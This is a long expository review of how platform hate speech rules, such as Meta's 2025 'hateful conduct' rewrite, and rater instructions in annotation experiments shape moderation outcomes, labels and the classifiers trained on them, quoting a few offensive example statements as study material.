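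It is not known whether Black users saw less abuse afterwards. Facebook did not publish removals by target group. It told the leader of its civil rights audit that it did not record which groups hate speech targeted, but the project's documents show that the company's researchers had gathered some such data.

### The ban on calling COVID-19 man-made

In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to a list of false claims about the virus that it would remove. It dropped the item on May 26, citing the continuing investigations into the origin of the virus. The same day, President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to look into the question again. Earlier that month, a group of scientists had argued in the journal *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained viable.

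Facebook's general idea of misinformation barely changed in those months. It still aimed to remove false claims that could do harm, but it no longer considered this claim settled enough to call false. Reviewers, though, used the list as their working definition, so the correct label for the same post was "misinformation" in April but not in June. A classifier trained on the April labels would have kept flagging the claim until someone relabeled the examples.

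The wording also left reviewers to guess whether someone who wrote "it came from a lab" meant an accident or a weapon, since a natural virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having manufactured it. Free-speech critics took the reversal as proof that platforms shouldn't remove claims about open scientific questions. A defender could answer that the platform had followed the best available advice and corrected itself when the advice changed, but that would do little to satisfy someone whose post was removed in March. Facebook does not appear to have published how many posts it removed under this item, so the size of the effect is unknown.

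A related rule in Meta's hate speech policy lasted much longer, until January 2025. It banned posts that blamed people for the existence of the coronavirus on the basis of a protected characteristic. This rule depended on a value judgment, because no finding about the virus's origin would make it fair to blame Chinese people in general. New evidence therefore gave Meta no reason to revisit it.

### The "hateful conduct" policy of January 2025

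On January 7, 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and rewrote much of it. Schneider (2025) compared the old and new texts in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Some of the speech he listed as newly permitted was still banned elsewhere in the policy. For example, the policy still bans comparing Black people to farm equipment, but now as a harmful stereotype instead of as a comparison with an object. The following account is based on Meta's own change log.

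| Statement | Before January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Banned | Explicitly allowed |
| Women should not serve in the military | Could count as economic exclusion | Explicitly allowed |
| Calling transgender people "it" | Banned by name | No longer mentioned |
| "I hate" a protected group | Banned by name | No longer mentioned |
| A protected group is worthless | Banned | Banned |

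The third and fourth rows leave reviewers to choose between the policy's introduction and its detailed list. The introduction still bans "expressions of contempt or disgust", but of these, the list bans only remarks suggesting that a group makes people sick. A reviewer who relies on the introduction would delete "I hate women", while one who relies on the list might leave it up. "White men are trash" probably still breaks the rules because it alleges worthlessness.

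The new text also gives up the equal treatment that Facebook defended in 2017. It bans calling Catholics mentally ill but allows the same remark about gay people, on the grounds that the subject comes up in political and religious debate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the old restrictions on immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Shelton and other critics at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, objected in *How Meta’s policy updates could encourage hate and threaten democracy* that the rewrite stripped protections from LGBTQ people, women, immigrants and people of color. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, argued that permitting more abuse can itself limit free speech, because people who face online hate often withdraw.

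Supporters of the rewrite argue that Meta had been removing posts wrongly. Kaplan wrote that the company had been "over-enforcing our rules, limiting legitimate political debate". *Scope Creep*, a 2023 review of eight platforms by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, had already criticized the spread of hate speech policies. Under a broad definition, people with unpopular opinions about immigration or gender can't tell in advance whether a reviewer will read them as attacks. Critics of over-enforcement didn't think Meta had gone far enough. In May 2025, MRC Free Speech America, part of a conservative media watchdog, took the company's account of its remaining mistakes as an admission that censorship had continued.

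### Fewer removals and steady prevalence

Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence threshold for others to remove a post, and waited for user reports before acting on less severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so this would mean at least a few hundred thousand wrongful removals daily. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

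Removals fell as well. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports 3.4 million items of hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram from January to March 2025, and a drop of as much as 50% in removals, including those for hateful content and bullying. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the decline came from the new definition and how much from the weaker search for violations. SMEX, a digital rights organization, points out that looking for fewer violations automatically reduces mistakes. If a company halves its removals and changes nothing else, it also halves its mistaken removals, but the share of removals that are mistaken stays the same.

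Later figures suggest that removals became somewhat more accurate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by mid-2026. The figure for December 2024 was 80 to 90%, but the two are comparable only if Meta calculated them in the same way.

Meta's main evidence that the changes did no harm is prevalence, its estimate, based on labeled samples, of how much of what people see breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed about the same in early 2025 for most kinds of violation, with small rises for bullying and for violent content on Facebook. In the first half of 2026, the exceptions were nudity and violent content. The prevalence of hateful conduct stayed about the same in both periods.

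Measured prevalence depends on the definition of hate speech. Suppose that before the rewrite, 30 of every 100,000 views were of hateful posts. After it, 40 are by the old definition, but the new definition excludes 10 of those. Measured prevalence is 30 per 100,000 both times, although people see a third more of what the old definition counted as hate speech. So a steady figure across January 2025 can't show that hate speech under the old definition stayed level. Measured prevalence can also change while the written rule stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labeled the samples.

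Comparing countries, with every post judged by the old definition, might have separated the effects of the new definition from those of the changes to enforcement. UltraViolet, an American women's rights group, quotes Kaplan as saying that the new definition applied worldwide immediately, while the enforcement changes would spread beyond the United States later. Outsiders could not make this comparison because Meta's published prevalence figures are global.

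### Abuse of members of Congress

In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. The comments came from the six months before Meta's changes and the six months after. CCDH judged both periods by Meta's current policies, according to *WIRED*'s *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), so the definition stayed the same throughout. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000. The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the hateful share rose by a smaller factor, from about 0.31% to 0.54%.

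| Type of comment | Before | After | Growth in number | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after | Growth in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 | 54 | 1.7 times |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8 | 14 | 1.7 times |
| Harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 | 71 | None |

Harassment grew exactly as fast as commenting overall. Meta had started recommending political content more actively, which probably brought many more people to politicians' pages. The number of threats quadrupled, and that matters more to a member of Congress than the rate. The rate is more useful for judging the moderation changes, and it rose by about 70% for hateful comments and threats.

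Weaker enforcement is a plausible cause of that rise. Researchers can only collect comments that Meta has left up, so the count rises when Meta removes less, even if people write the same things. Ynetnews, citing Meta's reports, says automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods. But the second period also covers the start of Donald Trump's second term, and new visitors to a politician's page may be angrier than regular followers. The study had no comparison group, such as politicians' pages on a platform that kept its rules. CCDH sorted the comments with language models and found the models about 79% accurate when people checked the results. Errors at a constant rate would inflate both periods alike, but misreading political insults that became common only in 2025 could distort the comparison.

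The new definition may also have contributed. The study applies current policies to both periods, so the change in definition can't directly affect the count, but this also excludes remarks that Meta banned in 2024 and now allows. The study can't rule out that users heard about the looser rules and became more abusive, including in ways the rules still forbid.

Meta replied, in AFP's *Watchdog* (2026), that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", and that it couldn't address the report because CCDH hadn't provided a copy before publication. Both sides' figures could be correct, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of Facebook, and abuse there could grow severalfold without noticeably changing the global average.

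UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* describes a survey of 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people, many of whom said they saw more hate after Meta rewrote its rules. The survey shows how people likely to be affected experienced the changes, but the results can't be generalized to all users. In a 2026 test, ADL researchers reported 253 Instagram posts that they considered extremist or antisemitic. Instagram removed eight posts and eleven accounts, according to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper. Meta's rules still ban dehumanizing speech and claims that Jews control governments or banks, so if the ADL read those rules correctly, most of the remaining posts stayed up because Meta didn't enforce them.

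Meta has begun to use language models for more of this work. In 2025, it trained some on its Community Standards and reported that they outperformed human reviewers in certain policy areas. In March 2026, it said that AI would also help to measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples used to measure prevalence, they may make the same mistake in applying a clause in both tasks, and the prevalence figure would then leave out the posts that enforcement had missed.

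## Experiments that show raters different instructions

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign raters to groups, give every group the same texts, and vary the instructions. If the labels differ by more than chance would explain, the instructions are the likely cause. The cause is harder to identify when a platform rewrites a rule, because the platform usually changes its enforcement too, and its users may react to the news.

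### Adding a short definition

For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected German tweets about the European refugee crisis with hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. Six of them first labeled the tweets themselves. All six knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38. They mention "the refugees will live off our money" as the kind of sentence that existing definitions leave to the reader's judgment. It generalizes and may be unfair, but it isn't clearly hate speech.

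They then recruited 56 people and showed them the same 20 tweets. Twenty-five saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

| | With Twitter's definition | Without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet is hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Twitter should ban it | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference on banning was statistically significant. People who saw the definition gave the same answer to both yes-or-no questions 96% of the time, which Ross and colleagues take as a sign that they had adjusted their opinions to fit it. A simpler explanation may be that the definition was Twitter's own rule and began "You may not promote violence", so anyone who thought a tweet met it already knew that Twitter banned such tweets. People without the definition seem to have been willing to leave up many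 tweets that they called hate speech.

Krippendorff's alpha stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 in both groups and on all three questions. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.66, even for work that can tolerate some uncertainty. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the hate speech label. But the two groups largely agreed about which tweets were worst. The share of people who called a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.90 with the share in the other.

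### Prescriptive and descriptive labeling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive labeling, which records raters' own views, and prescriptive labeling, which has raters apply one rule, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing a policy needs prescriptive ones. They argue that most projects don't choose between the two, and so produce labels that neither survey opinion properly nor apply one rule consistently.

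Both kinds of labeling have drawbacks. Descriptive labeling works like an opinion survey, so it may need dozens or even hundreds of raters per text to be representative. Prescriptive labeling requires someone to choose which view the labels should follow and then write guidelines that cover every kind of post. Guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the rules down, because outsiders can read them and object to them.

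In one experiment, researchers randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labeling the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset.

| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
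| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

When the criteria were a short definition, raters asked to apply them agreed with each other as little as raters asked for their personal feelings. The posts that divided one group were not systematically different from those that divided the other. The raters given the definition probably relied on their own views, as many raters in the German experiment may have done.

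These figures also give a rough estimate of how often each group called a tweet hateful, because chance agreement depends on how often raters use each label. If "hateful" was the rarer label, it made up about 20% of the judgments in the two groups without detailed guidelines and about 17% in the group with them. The guidelines made raters far more consistent without making them much stricter or more lenient overall.

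The experiment can't show which part of the guidelines was responsible, because they were longer than the short definition and contained more explanation and more rules.

### Length, content and exclusions

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, varied the length of a definition independently of its content. They asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, they wrote three definitions with different criteria, each in a short and a long version, and gave each rater one of the six. The long versions added explanations and examples of the same idea, but no borderline cases or exclusions.

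The content of a definition affected ratings more than its length did. Raters given a definition of linguistic bias as slanted word choice rated the articles 3.77 on average. The average was 3.40 with a definition about how grammar hides or assigns responsibility, and 2.97 with one about demeaning labels. Average ratings under the long and short versions differed by only 0.26. For gender, political and context bias, length had no detectable effect, while changing the content moved the averages by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

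Although the average rating shifted with the definition, people given the same definition still agreed little about individual articles. Alpha was 0.39 overall and only 0.17 for linguistic bias. It was slightly higher with long definitions (0.40) than with short ones (0.35). For three of the four kinds of bias, the choice of definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale, where a yes-or-no label would be most likely to change.

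Rules for difficult cases seem to raise agreement more. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labeling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three authors, all doctoral students, labeled 100 texts for each study without discussing them. One task was to decide whether a text was about the domestic politics of an adversary country, and their alpha was about 0.27. They then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they relabeled the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64.

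The new codebook probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. The same three people had already read the texts and had written the new rules, so they may have shared an understanding that the rules don't spell out. There was also no comparison group that relabeled the texts with the old codebook. Still, several recent language models, which had no part in the rewriting, agreed more closely with the three coders when given the new codebook, which suggests that the text itself helped. Judging whether a passage is about another country's politics also depends less on values than judging whether a sentence is hateful, so the result may not extend to hate speech, although the rise to 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that detailed rules can work there too.

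Together, the experiments suggest that a definition changes labels when it leads raters to look for something they otherwise would not, and raises agreement when it settles cases on which they would otherwise disagree. A short definition that restates what most people already understand by hate speech does little to change labels or raise agreement, and a longer one helps only if the added text settles such cases. For example, after reading ten more examples of abuse against minorities, a rater still would not know how to label "white men are trash", but one sentence excluding dominant groups would settle it. This remains an inference, because none of these experiments added an exclusion while keeping everything else the same.

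### Telling raters who may be speaking

Instructions can also change labels without changing the definition. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied how people rate tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" is a harmless way of saying "I saw him yesterday", but a rater who sees only the text may not know that.

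The researchers collected five judgments on each of 1,351 tweets under each of three sets of instructions. One group of raters saw only the tweet. A second group also saw a software estimate of the tweet's dialect and a note that dialect can indicate the author's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

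| | Tweet only | Likely dialect | Likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made raters significantly less likely to say that a text could offend anyone, but only the information about race made them significantly less likely to take offense themselves.

All three groups of raters answered the same question, so the change came from what they knew or assumed about the speaker. A definition that exempts reclaimed slurs therefore works only if raters get information about the speaker.

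The lower ratings may not be more accurate. About 75% of the raters were white, and some may have rated tweets as less offensive to avoid seeming prejudiced, especially when the instructions mentioned race. The experiment compared the groups' ratings with each other, not with the judgments of people who speak the dialect. But labels that raters produce without this information can also cause problems. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on two widely used datasets were more likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive.

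### Raters' own beliefs

People also bring beliefs to the task, and these might matter more than the instructions. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. The raters had no definition to follow, so this was descriptive labeling. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".

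Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, found these five posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's average ratings. Raters who thought hate speech does serious harm found the posts more offensive, with a correlation of 0.45. Race made less difference. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. For posts in African American English, the links with beliefs were much weaker. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of how racist those posts were, and no significant correlation with ratings of how offensive they were.

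Giving raters a definition does not remove such differences. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) gave all their raters the same one-sentence definition, which described hate speech as language intended to attack the dignity of a group by inciting violence or hatred. They dropped 371 people who mislabeled test posts with obvious answers or did not confirm that they understood the definition. The other 857 labeled 56 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims, Jews and liberals, and rated how friendly, helpful, violent and intelligent a typical member of each group was.

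Raters labeled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point of intelligence they attributed to it on an eight-point scale, or about 23% more at the highest rating than at the lowest. Each point lower raised the odds that they disagreed with other raters about a post mentioning the group by about 25%.

The design probably brought out these effects. Davani and colleagues deliberately chose posts that had divided the expert raters of an earlier project, and a one-sentence definition leaves much to judgment in such cases. The participants had shown only that they could apply the definition to easy cases. The study also had no group without a definition, so it can't show whether the definition weakened the influence of stereotypes.

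Other evidence suggests that raters' beliefs matter less. In the media bias experiment, Wessel and colleagues found that political orientation and attitudes to gender had effects of no more than 0.10 points on the six-point scale. But if that limit applies to each step on their eight-point political scale, the most liberal and most conservative raters could differ by up to 0.7 points, about as much as the largest effect of changing the definition.

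Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed four datasets of harmful language. In the two they analyzed in full, which included the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no single trait or attitude of the raters reliably predicted labels, but combinations did. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In a third dataset, raters' wish to see a particular comment removed strongly predicted how toxic they found it, but these two questions measure nearly the same thing. The statistical method is designed to discount small or uncertain effects, so it may have missed some real ones. The patterns also differed between datasets, so a finding about who labels harshly in one project may not hold in another.

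The results are compatible if raters' beliefs matter most where the instructions leave a case open. Röttger and colleagues assigned their raters at random, so the three groups probably held similar mixes of beliefs. Yet the group with detailed guidelines reached a kappa of 0.78, which suggests that those beliefs had little effect on its labels. A direct test would measure raters' beliefs and then randomly give them either a short definition or detailed guidelines for the same disputed posts. None of these hate speech studies did both.

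### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Raters may also follow rules that aren't in the guidelines. Coding teams discuss difficult cases while they work, and some of their decisions are never added to the published codebook. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) audited two political science codebooks by having language models apply them and then reading documents where the models' labels differed from the published ones.

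One codebook sorts statements about the results of European summits by whether they claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Less careful work could explain part of that gap, but Tai and Li also found a contradiction in the codebook. One passage classifies statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, but another allows credit for future actions. A statement that credits a particular government for something it should do next fits both rules, and the trained coders had presumably settled on one of them.

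The other codebook covers political violence in Pakistan. Tai and Li found almost identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants. Some were labeled as government attacks on civilians and others as attacks on non-state fighters. The label may depend on whether a coder regards a suspect's house as a civilian target, which people dispute on moral as well as factual grounds. Tai and Li treated the inconsistency as a problem with the published labels and did not rewrite the codebook to match them.

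They did rewrite other entries, and the models then reproduced the published labels more often. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the new wording measures the concept better, because the published labels may follow an unstated convention. Unstated conventions can also mislead anyone who checks hate speech labels against a published definition. If the raters agreed in a meeting that insults to men don't count, their labels for those insults will look like mistakes to a reader who has only the definition.

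### Better labels or more uniform ones

Pursuing agreement can make labels worse. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. Most had aimed for high agreement, partly because reviewers expect it, although several said it doesn't guarantee correct labels. One had worked on a team that coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Witnesses and lawyers kept interrupting each other, which made it hard to code sentence by sentence, so the team switched to longer passages to improve agreement. As a result, a claim that a woman "wanted to have sex" counted only once even if a lawyer repeated it three times, though repetition is likely to influence a jury.

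A project can nearly always raise agreement among raters by asking them an easier question. If a comment counts as hateful whenever it contains a word from a fixed list, raters will hardly ever disagree, but they will miss politely worded hatred and flag people who quote a slur to object to it. Nakamura and colleagues warn of a similar effect when a codebook tells raters to put every unclear case in the same category.

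Uniform labels have some value because two users who post the same sentence can reasonably expect the same treatment, even if they think the rule is wrong. The labels from Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines would therefore be more useful to a platform than those from the short definition. Whether they are also better labels of hate speech depends on whether one accepts the guidelines, and measuring agreement between raters can't settle that.

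Researchers can ask the same raters the same questions again some weeks later to distinguish real disagreement from carelessness. Someone who keeps giving the same unpopular answer probably holds a different view, while someone whose answers change may be tired or unsure. Projects rarely report this check: Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 did. Managers who treat all disagreement as error may even reject raters' work and refuse to pay for it when the instructions are at fault.

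Researchers who only want to know how common something is can also leave disputed cases undecided. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all of them first as negative and then as positive, and reporting the range. If 100 of 1,000 comments are clearly hateful and another 50 are disputed, between 10% and 15% are hateful. This doesn't help a platform, which has to decide whether to keep each of the 50 comments.

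## Experiments that retrain models on labels from different instructions

Classifiers trained on labels from different instructions can differ from each other less or more than the labels do, as in the invented example of the 50 disputed comments. To find out which happens, researchers have the same items labeled under several sets of instructions, train a separate copy of one model on each set of labels, and compare the copies on new items.

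Comparing the models' accuracy requires care because each score depends on which set of labels researchers check the model against. The same classifier, making the same decisions, could match 80% of one set and 70% of another.

### Marking features or judging a violation

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested a shortcut for labeling rule violations. If a forum bans obscene comments, for example, a developer can ask raters whether each comment contains obscene language and have software count every "yes" as a violation. Logically, this should give the same result as asking raters whether the comment breaks the rule.

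The researchers wrote four short codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which made an item a violation. The forum's code, for example, banned threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race, gender or religion. People labeled 2,000 images or comments for each code. One group marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and software then determined whether the item broke it. The other group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the decision. Twenty people from each group judged each item. Both groups used the same three features for each code, so this comparison differs from the one between prescriptive and descriptive labeling.

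The group that only marked features produced more violations under all four codes. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The gap was widest on items that divided the raters. For example, people agree that a suit is acceptable at the office but differ over how short a skirt must be to count as short.

Arithmetic could explain some of this gap. If a rater has a 20% chance of ticking each of three doubtful features, independently, the chance of at least one tick is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Someone who judges the item as a whole might call it a violation much less often. But the people who knew the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often than the people who didn't, which this arithmetic can't explain. Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap either. A third group learned the purpose of the task, for example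 that comments should be "respectful", without seeing the rule. Their labels still differed from those of the people who judged violations, and for comments the differences became more common.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know that a "yes" means a violation. A mistaken accusation, unlike a mistaken description, may harm the person accused. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly.

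They then fine-tuned one model on each group's labels, using ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT, a small language model, for comments. They tested both models on new items against labels from people who had judged violations. Under every code, the model trained on feature labels was less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. It had learned from answers people gave when nothing depended on them, and those answers count more of the doubtful items as violations. Its training labels did not reflect the leniency people show when they judge violations.

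Accuracy fell by as much as it did from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to labels from people who judged violations raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model, BERT, raised it by only 2.1%. The figures for comments are the least certain, because results varied widely between training runs and not all statistical tests showed a significant difference.

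In a preliminary analysis of the comments, the rates at which the two models predicted violations differed by about 13.5 points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for comments that mentioned women. The underlying labels had differed by less than 8 points on average. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different sets of comments, but a model that answers yes or no can enlarge a difference in its labels, as the classifiers in the invented example did.

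The extra flags are mistakes only if the lenient raters were right. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system built to reproduce human judgment should match what people decide when they know they are judging. A platform might reply that it wrote a strict rule and wants strict enforcement. The experiment can't settle which view is right, but it shows that a platform can, without changing a word of the rule, end up with a stricter policy than its own raters would apply.

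### Five layouts for one definition

The arrangement of the questions can also affect a model. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected new labels for 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five layouts of the labeling task, and three people labeled each tweet under each layout. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, whichever layout they were given.

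| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of hate speech labels varied by almost seven percentage points across layouts, so a gap of that size between datasets with different definitions could come from the layout alone. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use the single-screen layout, which takes the fewest clicks and produced the fewest positive labels.

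They fine-tuned BERT ten times on the labels from each layout, with a different random starting point each time. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful tweets that a classifier catches and the share of other tweets that it lets through. On the combined labels from all five layouts, the hate speech classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.70, and the offensive language classifiers between 0.77 and 0.80. The classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, matching the training labels to the test labels made a clear difference.

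Kern and colleagues also measured how much the five classifiers agreed with each other, so labels and models can be compared on one scale. The following figures are averages of the Krippendorff's alphas they report for each pair of layouts.

| | Majority labels | Classifiers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, all pairs of layouts | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Offensive language, single screen against the others | 0.65 | 0.71 |
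| Offensive language, the other four among themselves | 0.72 | 0.88 |

For hate speech, the classifiers differed much less than the labels they were trained on. Much of the disagreement in the labels was probably due to chance, since a majority vote of three raters can easily change with three different raters. The experiment didn't repeat any layout with new raters, so it can't separate chance from the effect of the layout.

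For offensive language, training raised agreement in every case, but the gap between the single screen and the other layouts doubled, from about 0.08 to 0.16. The single screen had made raters consistently less likely to mark tweets as offensive, and a classifier can learn a consistent tendency even while it smooths out random differences. If a definition shifts labels consistently, that shift would probably also survive training.

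### New definitions for old texts

In the doctoral thesis *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, Korre (2025) varied the definition itself. Crowdworkers relabeled texts from four existing sets of labels: hate speech and offensive language from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, aggression on Facebook, and toxicity in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The instructions and examples stayed the same, and only the term and its definition changed. The terms were toxic, abusive, offensive and hateful language, plus a catch-all category for text that was any of these.

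In the second half of the experiment, Korre fine-tuned BERT classifiers on the original labels and then checked their answers on held-out texts against both the original and the new labels. She did not train models on the new labels, so this half is weaker than it may seem. The table gives the accuracy of two of the classifiers on texts from their own datasets.

| Labels used for the test | Trained on Davidson's hate speech labels | Trained on Jigsaw's toxicity labels |
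|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| New, toxic | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| New, hateful | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| New, offensive | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| New, abusive | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New, any of the four | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The most informative figure is the 0.64 for hateful language in the first column. For that round, Korre used Davidson and colleagues' own definition, yet accuracy fell by 18 points, more than it did under the definition of toxicity. Something other than the definition must have changed the labels. The new raters were different people, and they answered a yes-or-no question, whereas the original raters chose between three categories. The other drops in the table may have similar causes, so they can't be attributed to the definitions alone.

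Both classifiers did comparatively well when the standard was toxicity or the catch-all category. Korre suggests that broad categories are easier for both people and models, and warns that this may be a drawback. A classifier can do well on a broad category without learning any of the distinctions in a narrower definition.

### The laws of three countries

In a related study, models did learn from labels made under different rules. For *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) took 100 tweets about women or immigrants that crowdworkers had already labeled hateful. Three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law judged whether each tweet was prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. Each worked for around ten hours, including three to read and summarize the laws.

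| Experts who called the tweet prosecutable | Greece | Italy | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Two | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| One | 32 | 17 | 22 |
| None | 48 | 58 | 59 |
| Average kappa between two experts | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The three laws looked about equally strict when the individual votes were added up. Of the 300 votes for each country, 76 favored prosecution under Greek law, 76 under Italian law and 68 under British law. The laws differed more in which tweets they covered, which these totals don't show. The Italian law does not cover gender, so most of the tweets fell outside it, while the experts found many attacks on immigrants punishable only under British law.

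The experts also disagreed about how to apply a single law. Two thought that the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third judged it prosecutable after considering when it was written and its reference to the border with Mexico. The experts had no guidance on whether to consider such background.

The researchers then fine-tuned four versions of BERT separately for each country. The models had to predict how many of the three experts would call a tweet prosecutable, and each prediction came from a model trained on the other 99 tweets. According to Korre's thesis, the best models were off by an average of 0.54 votes for Greece, 0.44 for Italy and 0.48 for the UK. A program that gave every tweet the same answer could have achieved average errors of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.68, so the models learned something, though 99 examples are not much to learn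 from. Adding 1,000 tweets labeled by a language model did not help.

These errors measure how well each model reproduced the judgments made under its own law. To measure the effect of the law, one would need to know how often the Italian and British versions of a model disagreed about the same tweet. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because there were so few tweets and the experts were so divided.

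### Examples in the instructions

Guidelines usually contain examples as well as a definition, and raters may learn a narrower idea from the examples than the definition intends. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this in 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Most were for question answering, and crowdworkers had written the questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples for a dataset followed one pattern, such as opening with "How long", and so did 61% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the pattern was much rarer, which suggests that the examples had caused it.

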